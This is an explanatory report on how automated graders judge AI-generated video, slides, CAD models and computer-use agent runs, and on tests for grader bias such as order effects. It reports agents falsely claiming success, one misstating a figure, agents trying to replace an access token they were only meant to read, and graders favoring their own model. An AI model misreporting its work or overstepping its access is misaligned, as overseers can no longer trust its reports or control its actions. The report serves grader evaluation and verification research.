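Video graders also have to judge what happens over time. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes VideoGen-RewardBench as a suitable test for graders of generated video. The benchmark covers visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the text. Grading motion separately makes sense because a video can have good individual frames but poor motion.

Suppose the requested video shows a hand placing five red cups to the left of a lamp, one at a time. The last frame could be correct even if all five cups appeared at once or one slid through the lamp. A grader that receives a few still frames can check the objects in each one but has little evidence of what happened between them. If a cup vanishes for 0.3 seconds, a grader that samples one frame per second has a 30% chance of getting a frame where the cup is missing. At four frames per second, at least one frame will show the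 fault, though the grader still has to notice it.

Ordinary software can detect some timing faults without a model. For example, a check of the video's length would catch the 8-second video delivered to a Remote Labor Index client who wanted 8 minutes.

Overall preferences are a poor reference for testing a video grader, since people in *AltRA-Test* barely agreed on them. A more useful test would have people mark each fault, its type and the moment it occurs. A team could then measure the grader's sensitivity to motion, physics and timing faults separately, and its specificity on videos without faults.

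## Grading slides, documents, drawings and 3D models

People see a generated picture much as a grader does. With a slide deck, floor plan or machine part, the client usually gets one or more files to open in another program, edit and pass on. These files can be unusable even when a picture of them looks perfect.

### From the file list to a verdict

The Remote Labor Index's bathroom project, where GPT-5.5 handed in an image generator's picture beside a malformed 3D model, is a good test of a grading procedure. The client supplied twelve files, including a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted several furniture layouts as well as the floor plan and renders. A grader could work through the project as follows:

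1. List the files that the brief calls for, and check that each one exists and opens. Here these are the floor plan, the furniture layouts and the renders. Add any 3D model that the renders should come from.
2. Open each file in the kind of program the client would use, such as Blender for a 3D scene.
3. Compare each presentation image with the file behind it. Render the 3D scene from the same viewpoint as the picture, and check that the walls, window and fixtures are in the same places. GPT-5.5's work fails here.
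4. Check the files against the brief and the client's own material. The dimensions on the plan should match the measurements the client supplied.
5. Decide whether the client would take the whole set as finished work.

A grader should compare the geometry of the picture and the scene, not their pixels, because professionals often retouch a render or adjust its lighting. Geometry matters even to a client who only wants pictures, because an image generator can draw a bathtub that would not fit in the measured room, and nobody can move a wall or choose another angle in its picture. In the engagement ring project, the client asked for an updated 3D model as well as renders in rose and yellow gold, so good pictures alone would not complete the order.

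Even a real 3D model may not be accepted. Fable 5 produced the strongest bathroom work of the three AI models that the Center for AI Safety compared, but the Center judged that a client would not accept it as finished.

Graders often don't open the native file and compare it with the rendered image. Some can't do this dependably because agents still operate professional 3D software unreliably, and others never receive the file. In *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build 3D parts from text descriptions, the grader receives only eight renderings of each part.

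Many graders also don't check deliverables against the client's material. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a set of office tasks called AA-Briefcase. The rubric grader for these tasks receives the deliverable as text and images but not the source files, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. When a report copies the wrong revenue figure from a spreadsheet, the grader can catch the error only if the rubric gives the right figure.

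The AA-Briefcase grader gets a note in place of the content when the software cannot read a file's format. It is instructed to fail any check for which it sees no evidence, so a good file could fail just because its format is unsupported. A team that needs accurate acceptance verdicts should record "could not open" as a separate result and send those files to a person.

### Files that look different on another computer

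A presentation file often names its fonts without containing them. If the grader's computer lacks a font, it substitutes another, and the text may take up more room. Suppose a heading fills 19 cm of a text box 20 cm wide. In a font that is 10% wider, the heading needs 20.9 cm, so it wraps onto a second line and may cover the chart below. The grader then marks the slide down for a fault that a client with the original font wouldn't see.

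OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had this problem. It had substitutes with matching letter widths for most fonts, such as Liberation Sans for Arial. But Patwardhan and colleagues report that some of the professionals' files used fonts it lacked, so these files looked different than they would with the right fonts. OpenAI's models made their deliverables with the same software packages as the grader, so missing fonts probably hurt the professionals' work more than the models'. A developer can reduce this error by listing the fonts in each file before rendering it and installing any that are missing.

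Unusual characters cause similar trouble. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated for GDPval contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared after Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to avoid emojis, nonstandard bullet points and a special type of hyphen.

The same prompt required GPT-5 to inspect its work before handing it in. GPT-5 had to convert every page or slide to an image and look for text or graphics that were cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It also had to write code to check for blank pages and overlaps, compare the files with the request, and open each file to check for corruption. It had to fix any fault it found and then repeat all the checks.

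| | Before the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected images of their work | 15% | 97% |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |

Experts also preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often. Patwardhan and colleagues credit the inspections with part of the improvement. The prompt also contained advice on fonts, characters and chart size, so the figures do not show how much the inspections helped by themselves.

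Nearly every agent looked at its slides, yet 64% of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors. GPT-5 either did not notice these errors or could not repair them. A grader built on GPT-5 would also miss the errors it did not notice, though newer models may notice more.

A grader should render a deck in the client's program where it can, because text layout can differ between programs. GPT-5 used LibreOffice to make its images, but a client may well open the deck in PowerPoint.

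### OpenAI's grader for GDPval

OpenAI built this grader on GPT-5 and trained it to compare a model's deliverable with a professional's as an expert would. The grader's agreement with an expert is 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite deliverables. These scores are averaged over the experts who judged the deliverable. Suppose one expert prefers the model's slide deck, one calls a tie and one prefers the professional's. If the grader prefers the model's, the agreement is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Over three runs on 208 of the 220 public tasks, agreement averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

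The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to models' tendency to favor their own answers. This is a serious weakness for OpenAI, because a developer most needs accurate grades for its own best models.

These figures exclude 12 tasks because of the grader's technical limits. The grader had no internet access, so it could not grade tasks such as finding and downloading music. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. It also had limited ability to transcribe speech and handled other sounds poorly.

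The agreement measure counts errors for and against the model equally, so 65.7% agreement does not show whether the grader's win rates are too high. One outside test suggests they can be. In Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, GPT-5 attempted the tasks at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI's grader gave it a score of 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points. On OpenAI's own leaderboard, GPT-5 won 31.9% of comparisons and won or tied 34.6%, or about 33% with ties counted as half. The 14-point gap could come partly from differences in setup, since the code tool OpenAI had used was not available in Inspect Evals. But a grader that favors its own model would also produce a gap in this direction.

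OpenAI offered the grader as an experimental online service in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) and said it was not reliable enough to replace experts. OpenAI has since stopped accepting requests for hosted grading, according to the GDPval page of EvalScope, a software package for testing models. That claim rests on EvalScope, because OpenAI's 2025 announcement still lists the service. EvalScope also summarizes the current guidance, under which expert comparison is the standard and a team's own automated grader gives only a rough, unofficial estimate. OpenAI is also retiring the general grading tools in its developer platform, which are a separate product.

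Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with a panel of models as graders. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard with an Elo rating (the kind of score used in chess) of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating is uncertain by about 25 points either way. The scale is set by fixing another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so the ratings rank models against each other but do not measure how often a client would accept their work.

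A grader that predicted the experts' preferences perfectly would still make a poor acceptance test, because it would reject a lot of usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In about 29% of their ratings, these experts called GPT-5's work "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23% they preferred it to the professional's, and in the remaining 48% or so they found it acceptable but weaker.

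### Slides

Automated graders agree with people more about how a slide is built than about how it looks. *SLIDEFORGE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both with an agent that edits PowerPoint decks. The agent first breaks each slide into components, such as a table or a flowchart, and can then restyle the deck to a theme such as "warm, cozy, domestic". Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded images of the restyled slides from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including readability and faithfulness to the original information, and had to cite something visible for each score.

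Eight people then scored a sample of the same outputs, including 30 restyled decks, with the same criteria.

| | Rank correlation with people | Same winner | Same order within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking slides into components | 0.78 | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Restyling | 0.48 | 73.3% | 72.6% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well defined the criteria are. Whether a background feels cozy is more a matter of taste than whether two components on a slide overlap. The restyling figures are also imprecise. If the 73.3% means 22 of the 30 decks, the 95% interval is 56% to 86%.

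People also scored the agent's restyled decks higher than the grader did, averaging 7.9 out of 10. The grader's averages for the three themes ranged from 5.9 to 6.6, on a larger set of decks. With a pass mark of 7, the average deck would pass on people's scores but fail on the grader's. As with image scorers, the pass mark has to be based on work that people have accepted or rejected.

None of these scores measures whether the client can still edit the slides. A program can turn a slide into a single picture that looks identical, and the client won't notice until they try to fix a typo. Zheng and colleagues checked for this with software that counts the objects in the file that aren't pictures.

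| Deck | Editable objects per slide | Share of slide area they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 62% |
| SLIDEFORGE | 72.8 | 50% |
| GPT-Image-2 with Claude | 32.4 | 32% |
| AutoPresent | 11.9 | 50% |

Counting a slide's objects can reveal flattening that doesn't show in an image, but it is a crude measure of how editable the slide is. AutoPresent, an earlier slide-making system, kept as much of the slide area editable as SLIDEFORGE did, with a sixth as many objects. An agent could also raise its count by putting every word in its own text box, which would make the slide harder to edit. A better test is to make a typical edit, such as changing a number in a chart's data, and see whether the chart updates.

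### Charts

Graders and people have agreed on charts about as closely as on any visual output, at least where both apply explicit criteria. The grader Rahman and colleagues used for interactive charts passes a chart only if it loads with the right controls and real data, and scores at least 3 out of 5 on each of readability, visual quality and correctness.

Two annotators rated charts from GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 using the same criteria as the grader. Their ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the criterion. A grader can correlate highly with people and still be consistently too lenient, but the pass rates were also close. People passed 29.9% of the two models' single-step charts. On the full benchmark, the grader passed 12.3% of GPT-4o's and 41.5% of Claude's, an average of 26.9%. In four repeat runs on another set of charts, the grader's pass rate varied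 by no more than one point.

People and the grader followed the same rule, so their agreement does not show whether the rule matches human acceptance. For example, a chart can pass with 3 out of 5 for correctness, but a client who needs the right numbers might well reject it.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a script that changed each control and checked whether the chart responded. It sometimes missed working controls because the models built them in unusual ways. A developer can still use such a script, but should recheck a chart that fails before rejecting it.

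### Drawings and 3D models

Graders are much less reliable when the verdict depends on exact geometry. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) tested six vision-language models on whether a rendered part matched an engineering drawing. They scored between 52% and 67% on 1,000 items, where guessing would score about 50% if half of the pairs matched. The range was the same whether or not the drawings included dimensions.

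Dimensions may have helped so little because a render has no scale. A grader can compare proportions in it but cannot tell whether a hole is 8 mm or 10 mm wide. Ordinary software can measure the hole in the native computer-aided design (CAD) file. The file also contains shapes that a picture hides, since a part with complex curved surfaces can have a plain outline from the side.

Graders also miss small violations of the rules in drawings. In *SketchVLM* (2026), models draw on top of images, for example to mark a route through a maze. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large differences in scores more than small ones, was 0.84 between people and 0.51 between people and the grader. The grader could miss a route that cut through a wall, and it agreed with people less on drawings that broke the maze's rules, which are the most important to catch. If the route and walls are available as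 coordinates, a few lines of code can find every crossing.

Results for 3D models conflict. In *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026), a vision-language model and professional industrial designers agreed on 93.4% of generated objects. The strength of that agreement depends on how many objects passed. Cohen's kappa would be 0.63 if both passed 90% of the objects, but only 0.31 if both passed 95%.

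The results of *neuralCAD-Edit* (2026) are less encouraging. It compared how people and three AI models rated edits to existing CAD models, some made by human experts and some by AI. GPT-5.2 was the best of the three graders, but its ratings had only a limited correlation with people's. Gemini 3 Pro accepted a very high share of the edits. All three rated human and AI edits much closer together than people did, so they may become less useful as AI edits approach human quality. Edits may be harder to grade than new objects because the grader has to detect a small change and check that nothing else changed.

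A calibration test depends on what the people see as well as what the grader sees. In *Text2CAD-Bench*, three students with engineering backgrounds scored parts from the same eight renderings as the grader, and the students' ranking of seven models was largely the same as the grader's. This is a fair test of how well the grader reads pictures. But if a part has an internal fault that none of the eight views shows, the students and the grader will both miss it and appear to agree. A stricter test would let people open and measure the CAD file while the grader works from its usual evidence, then count the faults that only the people find.

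## Grading agents from screenshots and recordings

An agent that shops online or changes a setting may leave no file to inspect, so the grader has to judge from the screen whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything it shouldn't have. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped. GPT-4o, the grader, wrongly judged that the agent had bought the cereal and passed the run.

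### What the record contains

The record of a run usually contains every action, such as a click or typing, and a screenshot for each step. It may also contain the page tree, a text outline of the page with details such as whether a box is checked. The record also includes the agent's own account, which consists of the reasoning it wrote along the way and its closing message to the user.

The agent's account can mislead a grader because the agent may be wrong about what happened. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the grader accepted the claim. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes agents that report clicking a button when the screen shows the click missed.

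Newer graders have the same weakness. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 runs that people had labeled. Failed runs easily fooled the models when the agent declared the task complete. On the 284 hardest runs, the models averaged 52% accuracy and the best scored below 70%, although human annotators had also disagreed about most of those runs.

Hiding the agent's closing message from the grader causes a different problem, because that message is sometimes what the user asked for. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the agent found the names of the Brooklyn neighborhood maps a user wanted but never passed them on. A grader that doesn't read the message can't catch this omission.

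In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) sensibly let the grader use the agent's claims to decide where to look, but they accept only an observation, such as a later screenshot or a saved file, as proof that a requirement is met. A screenshot taken before an action doesn't count as proof, since it shows only what the agent was about to do.

### Expert labels and scripted checks

*AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. Six experts labeled the runs for success, for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and for repetition without progress. Two experts labeled one group of runs and agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

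Lù and colleagues compared model graders with the scripted checks that come with the tasks, which are short programs that compare the final answer, the web address or a stored record with an expected value.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with page tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |

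No model grader reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. The scripts accepted fewer failed runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones. One script rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it was written to accept only the name. Such errors can change how agents rank. On the WebArena tasks, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o when graded by the scripts (29.5% to 25.6%) but a lower one when graded by the experts (33.3% to 42.3%).

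Scripts seem most reliable when the outcome is a stored record. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) audited 150 runs that scripts had marked as failures. Two models labeled every run, and people reviewed 104 of them. The audit found that 16 runs had succeeded and another seven had failed because the task or its setup was broken. It found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, where the scripts read records in business software, but five among 23 on WebArena, where many scripts match text. The audit covered only rejected runs, so it doesn't measure false acceptances.

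The model graders were nearly useless for detecting side effects. The published figures imply that GPT-4o mini, given the page tree, flagged about 700 of 1,106 runs and caught 51 of the roughly 72 that had side effects. Only 7% of its flags were correct, about the same as if it had flagged runs at random.

The experts' labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labeled successful and judged eight of them to be failures. In one task, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. If the labels are too lenient, the graders' true precision is lower than the figures in the table.

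### When images help and when they distract

Lù and colleagues also varied what GPT-4o mini received in addition to the agent's actions and reasoning.

| Additional evidence | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Page tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Graders had the highest precision with the screenshot and the highest sensitivity with the page tree. All four models that Lù and colleagues tested both ways were more sensitive with the tree, but GPT-4o was also slightly more precise with it. Adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision.

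Page trees can give a grader information that a screenshot lacks. In one *VeriCUA* run, the final screenshot showed cheap shoes and looked right. The tree showed that the agent had run a keyword search instead of opening the requested category, and that some prices were above the limit. Across the WebArena runs, adding trees to screenshots raised the share of runs the grader could decide from 33% to 75%, while accuracy stayed at 80%.

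Recordings appeared to interfere with GPT-4o's grading in *BrowserArena* by Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025). People submitted web tasks, watched two agents attempt each one, and picked the better agent or called a tie. GPT-4o then judged each pair of runs in the same way, using the text traces, animated recordings, or both. The intervals below treat each figure as a proportion of 25 tasks.

| Evidence | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
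|---|---|---|
| Text trace | 79% | 60% to 90% |
| Text trace and recording | 68% | 48% to 83% |
| Recording | 48% | 30% to 67% |

GPT-4o stated higher confidence when it had only the recording, even though that was when it agreed with people least often. A team should therefore check stated confidence against human verdicts before using it to decide which of the grader's verdicts to trust.

The sample is far too small to show that adding recordings hurts. The drop from 79% to 68% is about three tasks. Even if those were the only verdicts that changed, chance would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. The drop to 48% is harder to attribute to chance. The human votes were also noisy, since people agreed with each other only 57.6% of the time, or 83% with ties excluded.

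One plausible explanation is that the trace gives each step's goal and action in words, while a recording shows many pages without indicating which ones matter. A grader may therefore do better with a few well-chosen images than with the whole recording.

### Choosing key screenshots

The last screenshot may not show a filter that the agent set 20 steps earlier, but a hundred screenshots can bury the one that matters. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a grader called WebJudge to deal with this. It grades runs on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites:

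1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a threshold. According to *FocusMem* (2026), the official settings keep scores of 3 or higher, up to 50 screenshots.
3. It reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

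WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time when it used o4-mini. A grader that used only the last screenshot reached 79.5%. The grader from WebVoyager, an older set of web tasks, reached 78.7% using all the screenshots and the agent's closing message. The other two graders got much worse on longer runs. WebJudge ignores the closing message because false claims in it had led WebVoyager's grader to accept failed runs.

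A grader that picks screenshots by their relevance to the whole task can still end up without evidence for one requirement. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the face wash that a magazine recommends on Amazon. If the product pages score highest, the grader may leave out the magazine article. Rosset and colleagues' grader avoids this by scoring every screenshot against every rubric item and keeping the few most relevant to each item. When scores tie, it keeps the later screenshot.

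Their grader also scores the rubric twice, first from the text and then with screenshots, and treats differences between the two scores as signs of possible false claims. It caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement when the page it had read gave 2.8%.

Rosset and colleagues tested the graders on 140 runs labeled by their own staff and 106 labeled by outside annotators. The false acceptance rate here is the share of human-rejected runs that the grader accepted.

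| Grader and model | False acceptance, 140 runs | Sensitivity, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | Sensitivity, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Rosset and colleagues', GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

With a newer model, the older graders accepted fewer bad runs but rejected more good ones. Rosset and colleagues' grader has the lowest false acceptance rate in both samples. Its 8% rate on the 106 runs is a better guide to new runs than its 1% rate on the 140, because they developed the grader on the 140. Only about one in six of the 106 runs succeeded, so the published figures imply that roughly four in ten of the runs the grader accepted had failed.

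The outside annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the grader's reasoning and could change their verdicts. They changed 34, 31 of them from success to failure, and kappa between annotators and grader rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Some changes clearly corrected human mistakes, as when the grader found a cheaper Porsche in the search results than the one the agent had chosen. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, so a calibration set should keep the verdicts they gave before seeing the grader's reasoning.

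A false acceptance figure depends on its denominator. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 4.7% for a grader modeled on WebJudge, which is seven false acceptances among all 150 runs. If half of the runs had failed, the grader would have accepted about 9% of the failed runs, which is the rate used above. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people reviewed 480 runs that the grader had accepted and found 475 full successes, five partial successes and no failures. That is a precision of 99%, but precision depends on the agents' success rate as well as on the grader.

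Another approach is to let the grader choose which screenshots to open. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on human-recorded desktop runs, typically more than 100 steps long. It created failures by pairing a good recording with a slightly different instruction. In one case, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon.

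When GPT-5.5 received the whole record at once, it accepted 56.4% of the good runs and 19.3% of the bad ones. With tools for inspecting the record, it accepted 71.8% of the good runs and 10.0% of the bad ones. The tools didn't help every model. With them, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 75.3% of the good runs, down from 93.8%, while the share of bad runs it accepted fell only from 38.5% to 34.6%.

### Checking the final state

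Some failures don't appear in any screenshot. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* gives the examples of a correct spreadsheet that the agent closed without saving and an edited image that it never exported. A grader with access to the machine can look for the saved file.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders against human verdicts on 361 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted. All the graders used the same model. The false acceptance rates below are approximations calculated from the published precision, sensitivity and accuracy.

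| Evidence | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 73.8% | 72.8% | about 24% |
| Last screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 77.2% | about 14% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 88.2% | about 25% |
| Last 15 screenshots, all actions and the agent's text | 84.7% | 89.5% | about 25% |
| Chosen screenshots and the live machine | 92.9% | 95.2% | about 12% |

Extra screenshots helped graders recognize good runs but did not reduce false acceptances. The grader with access to the machine did well on both measures. The graders also had different instructions, so the evidence available to each may not explain the whole gap. To save time, Cui and colleagues' grader starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, then opens earlier screenshots, and checks the machine only if it still can't decide.

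*VeriCUA* provides a cleaner comparison on phone tasks, using scripted checks as the reference. The grader's sensitivity rose from 57.6% with the screen alone to 87.9% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three of 41 failed runs in both cases.

However, a state check has to check the right data. Programs that a model wrote without first exploring the application had false acceptance rates of 17% to 26% across phone, desktop and scientific software, no better overall than a grader given only the last screenshot (15% to 28%). *VeriCUA*'s grader first locates where an application stores its data, and its rates were 5% to 14%. Part of that advantage comes from leaving 18% to 30% of runs undecided, which counted as rejections. A team using such a grader would have to discard those runs or send them to people.

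Checking that the requested result exists also won't show what else the agent changed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a task in which agents only had to read an access token, a kind of password, but agents built on three of the four models tried to replace it. Comparing the system's state before and after a run can expose such changes. In *VeriCUA*, an agent that had to record one video recorded three, and only the grader that checked the phone's stored media rejected the run.

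The recording is still necessary when the task restricts how the agent may work. For instance, the *OSReward* annotators marked a correct answer as a failure if the agent had guessed it without checking, and the final state would not reveal such a guess.

On live websites, a grader usually can't read the site's database, but it may be able to see the requests the browser sent. These can show whether the agent applied a filter. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement with people for a grader that uses this evidence, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge on runs by the same three agents. The new grader also ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests may account for only part of the gain.

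## Testing a grader for systematic errors

If a grader wrongly rejects one slide deck and wrongly accepts the next, the two errors cancel in an average. But if it always leans toward the first of two images, grading more images won't cancel the error. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) measured this effect with 729 pairs of images for which people's preferences were known. One grader chose the image people preferred in 86.6% of pairs when that image came first, but in only 45.1% when it came second.

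Suppose a team uses this grader to compare image models A and B, which people prefer equally often, and always shows A's image first. The grader picks A in 86.6% of the pairs where A's image is better and in 54.9% of the pairs where B's is better, so A appears to win about 71% of the time. Adding more pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure. Random errors would make a real difference between A and B harder to detect, but they would not favor one of two equal models.

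### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test is to change one thing about an output and grade both versions. Some changes should alter the verdict, such as deleting a wall from a 3D model, and others should not, such as renaming the file. A team needs both kinds of test because a grader that accepts everything never changes its verdict after a harmless change, and one that rejects everything never accepts a defective output.

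1. Choose items by people's verdicts, not the grader's. Items that the grader has just accepted can only move down, so chance variation would look like a reaction to the change.
2. Change one thing and keep everything else the same, including the instructions and the order of the evidence.
3. Have a person confirm that the change does, or does not, alter their own verdict.
4. Grade each version in a separate session, and grade the original twice to see how often the verdict changes by itself.
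5. Count the changes in each direction. A systematic error moves most of them the same way.

The team plants a visual defect by damaging one part of work that people accepted, for example by moving a heading over a chart. Suppose the grader accepts 90 of 100 originals and still accepts 40 of those 90 after the damage. It caught 50 of 90 defects, or 56%. The ten originals it had already rejected don't show whether it noticed the damage. The team should vary the defects, since a grader may catch far more of one set than of another, as in *WebRISE*.

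The same method works for two errors described earlier. Renaming a working button tests whether a grader rejects equivalent features, and showing the grader two identical outputs tests whether it calls too few ties.

### Swapping the order

For pairwise comparison, the grader judges every pair twice, with the outputs in opposite orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a study of text graders, sorts the results into four groups. These are invented counts for 200 pairs:

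| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 130 |
| Tie both times | 20 |
| Same position wins both times, so the winner reverses | 34 |
| A tie once and a winner once | 16 |

The grader is consistent on 150 of 200 pairs (75%) and reverses its preference on 34 (17%). In the study itself, four graders that had to choose a winner reversed on 24% to 53% of pairs.

A high reversal rate can come from guessing as well as from position bias, since a grader that guesses at random will pick the same position twice on half of all pairs. In *TASTE* (2026), six graders compared graphic designs, and their reversal rates ranged from 44% to 87%. Three had rates between 44% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These three also matched the designers' majority on only 55% to 57% of the pairs they judged consistently, so they may have been mostly guessing.

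When a grader's preference changes with the order of the pages, counting how often it favors each position helps distinguish position bias from guessing, because a grader that guesses will favor each position about equally often. In *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's preference depended on the order in 14.8% of pairs, favoring the second page in 11.8% and the first in 3.0%, despite instructions to ignore the order.

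Better models and different labels do not reliably remove order bias. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on image pairs differed by 30 points between the two orders. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among several images. When it only had to name its choice, it picked the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if order had no effect. When random codes replaced the letters A to D, it picked the first image 51.8% of the time.

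Position can also bias graders that score one output at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some text graders favor a score because of where it appears in the rubric's list of possible scores. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score listed too often, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last one too often.

The size of the bias also depends on the material. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a general-purpose grader, reversed its preference on 30% of the pairs in one video test set and 10% in another. A team should therefore run the swap test on its own outputs.

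### Averaging over both orders

Averaging the scores from both orders helps most when the bias is strong. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, averaging raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.7 points for four of five graders, compared with asking once in a random order. It did not help the fifth, whose accuracy differed by only seven points between the orders. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, balancing the order of the scores brought text graders into closer agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, mainly where the bias was strong, and made none clearly worse.

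Calling a tie whenever the two orders conflict works less well. When Li and colleagues did this, agreement with experts fell by up to 2.7 points and never rose by more than 0.1. Experts judged the conflicting pairs to be ties no more often than wins or losses, so a forced tie was usually wrong.

A team can also accept only the verdicts that stay the same in every order the outputs are shown, and send the rest to people. In one test in *When the Judge Acts*, this kept 46% of the prompts, and the grader's advantage over a random choice was 2.6 times as large on those prompts as on the full set. Consistent verdicts can still be inaccurate. The graders in *TASTE* matched designers on at most 66% of the pairs they judged consistently.

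A rubric based on human preferences may reduce a grader's position bias. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, such a rubric raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in the unfavorable order from 49.9% to 79.8%, though some bias remained.

### Removing or replacing the image

*MM-JudgeBias* (April 2026) is a broad test of whether graders use all the evidence they receive. Lee and colleagues built 1,804 samples from 29 existing datasets and tested 26 models as graders. Each sample has a question, an image and a model's answer. The grader scores the answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine changes.

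| Bias type | Change | Correct reaction | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominance | Replace the image with a black one | Lower score | 0.29 |
| Image dominance | Delete the question | Lower score | 0.32 |
| Response dominance | Do both | Lower score | 0.55 |
| Instruction misalignment | Use an unrelated question | Lower score | 0.98 |
| Image misalignment | Use an unrelated image | Lower score | 0.52 |
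| Detail description | Add a description of the image to the question | Same score | 0.86 |
| Unnecessary image | Add an unrelated image to a text-only task | Same score | 0.91 |
| Visual transformation | Alter the image's appearance but not its meaning | Same score | 0.84 |
| Texture insertion | Print the question or keywords on the image | Same score | 0.87 |

The first five rows use a measure called Bias-Deviation (BD). For an original score y and a new score ŷ, it is the average of

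max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

over all answers with an original score above 1. It shows how far the score fell toward the bottom of the scale. In one case, an answer added up numbers along a spiral, and GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10. With a black image in place of the spiral, GPT-5.1 gave it 10 again, so BD is 0/9 = 0. If the score had fallen to 4, BD would be 6/9 = 0.67.

The other four rows use Bias-Conformity (BC), the average of

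1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

which is 1 when the score stays the same. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 5 out of 10 to an answer that called a travel bag a laptop bag. It became more favorable after Lee and colleagues added a description that mentioned the bag's "flat, rectangular shape". If the score had risen to 8, BC would be 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Higher is better for both measures, and the overall score is the average across the nine types. A grader that gave every answer an 8 would have a BD of 0 and a BC of 1, for an overall score of 4/9, or 0.44. The models' average of 0.68 should be compared with that baseline.

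| Grader | No image (BD) | No question (BD) | Neither (BD) | Wrong image (BD) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
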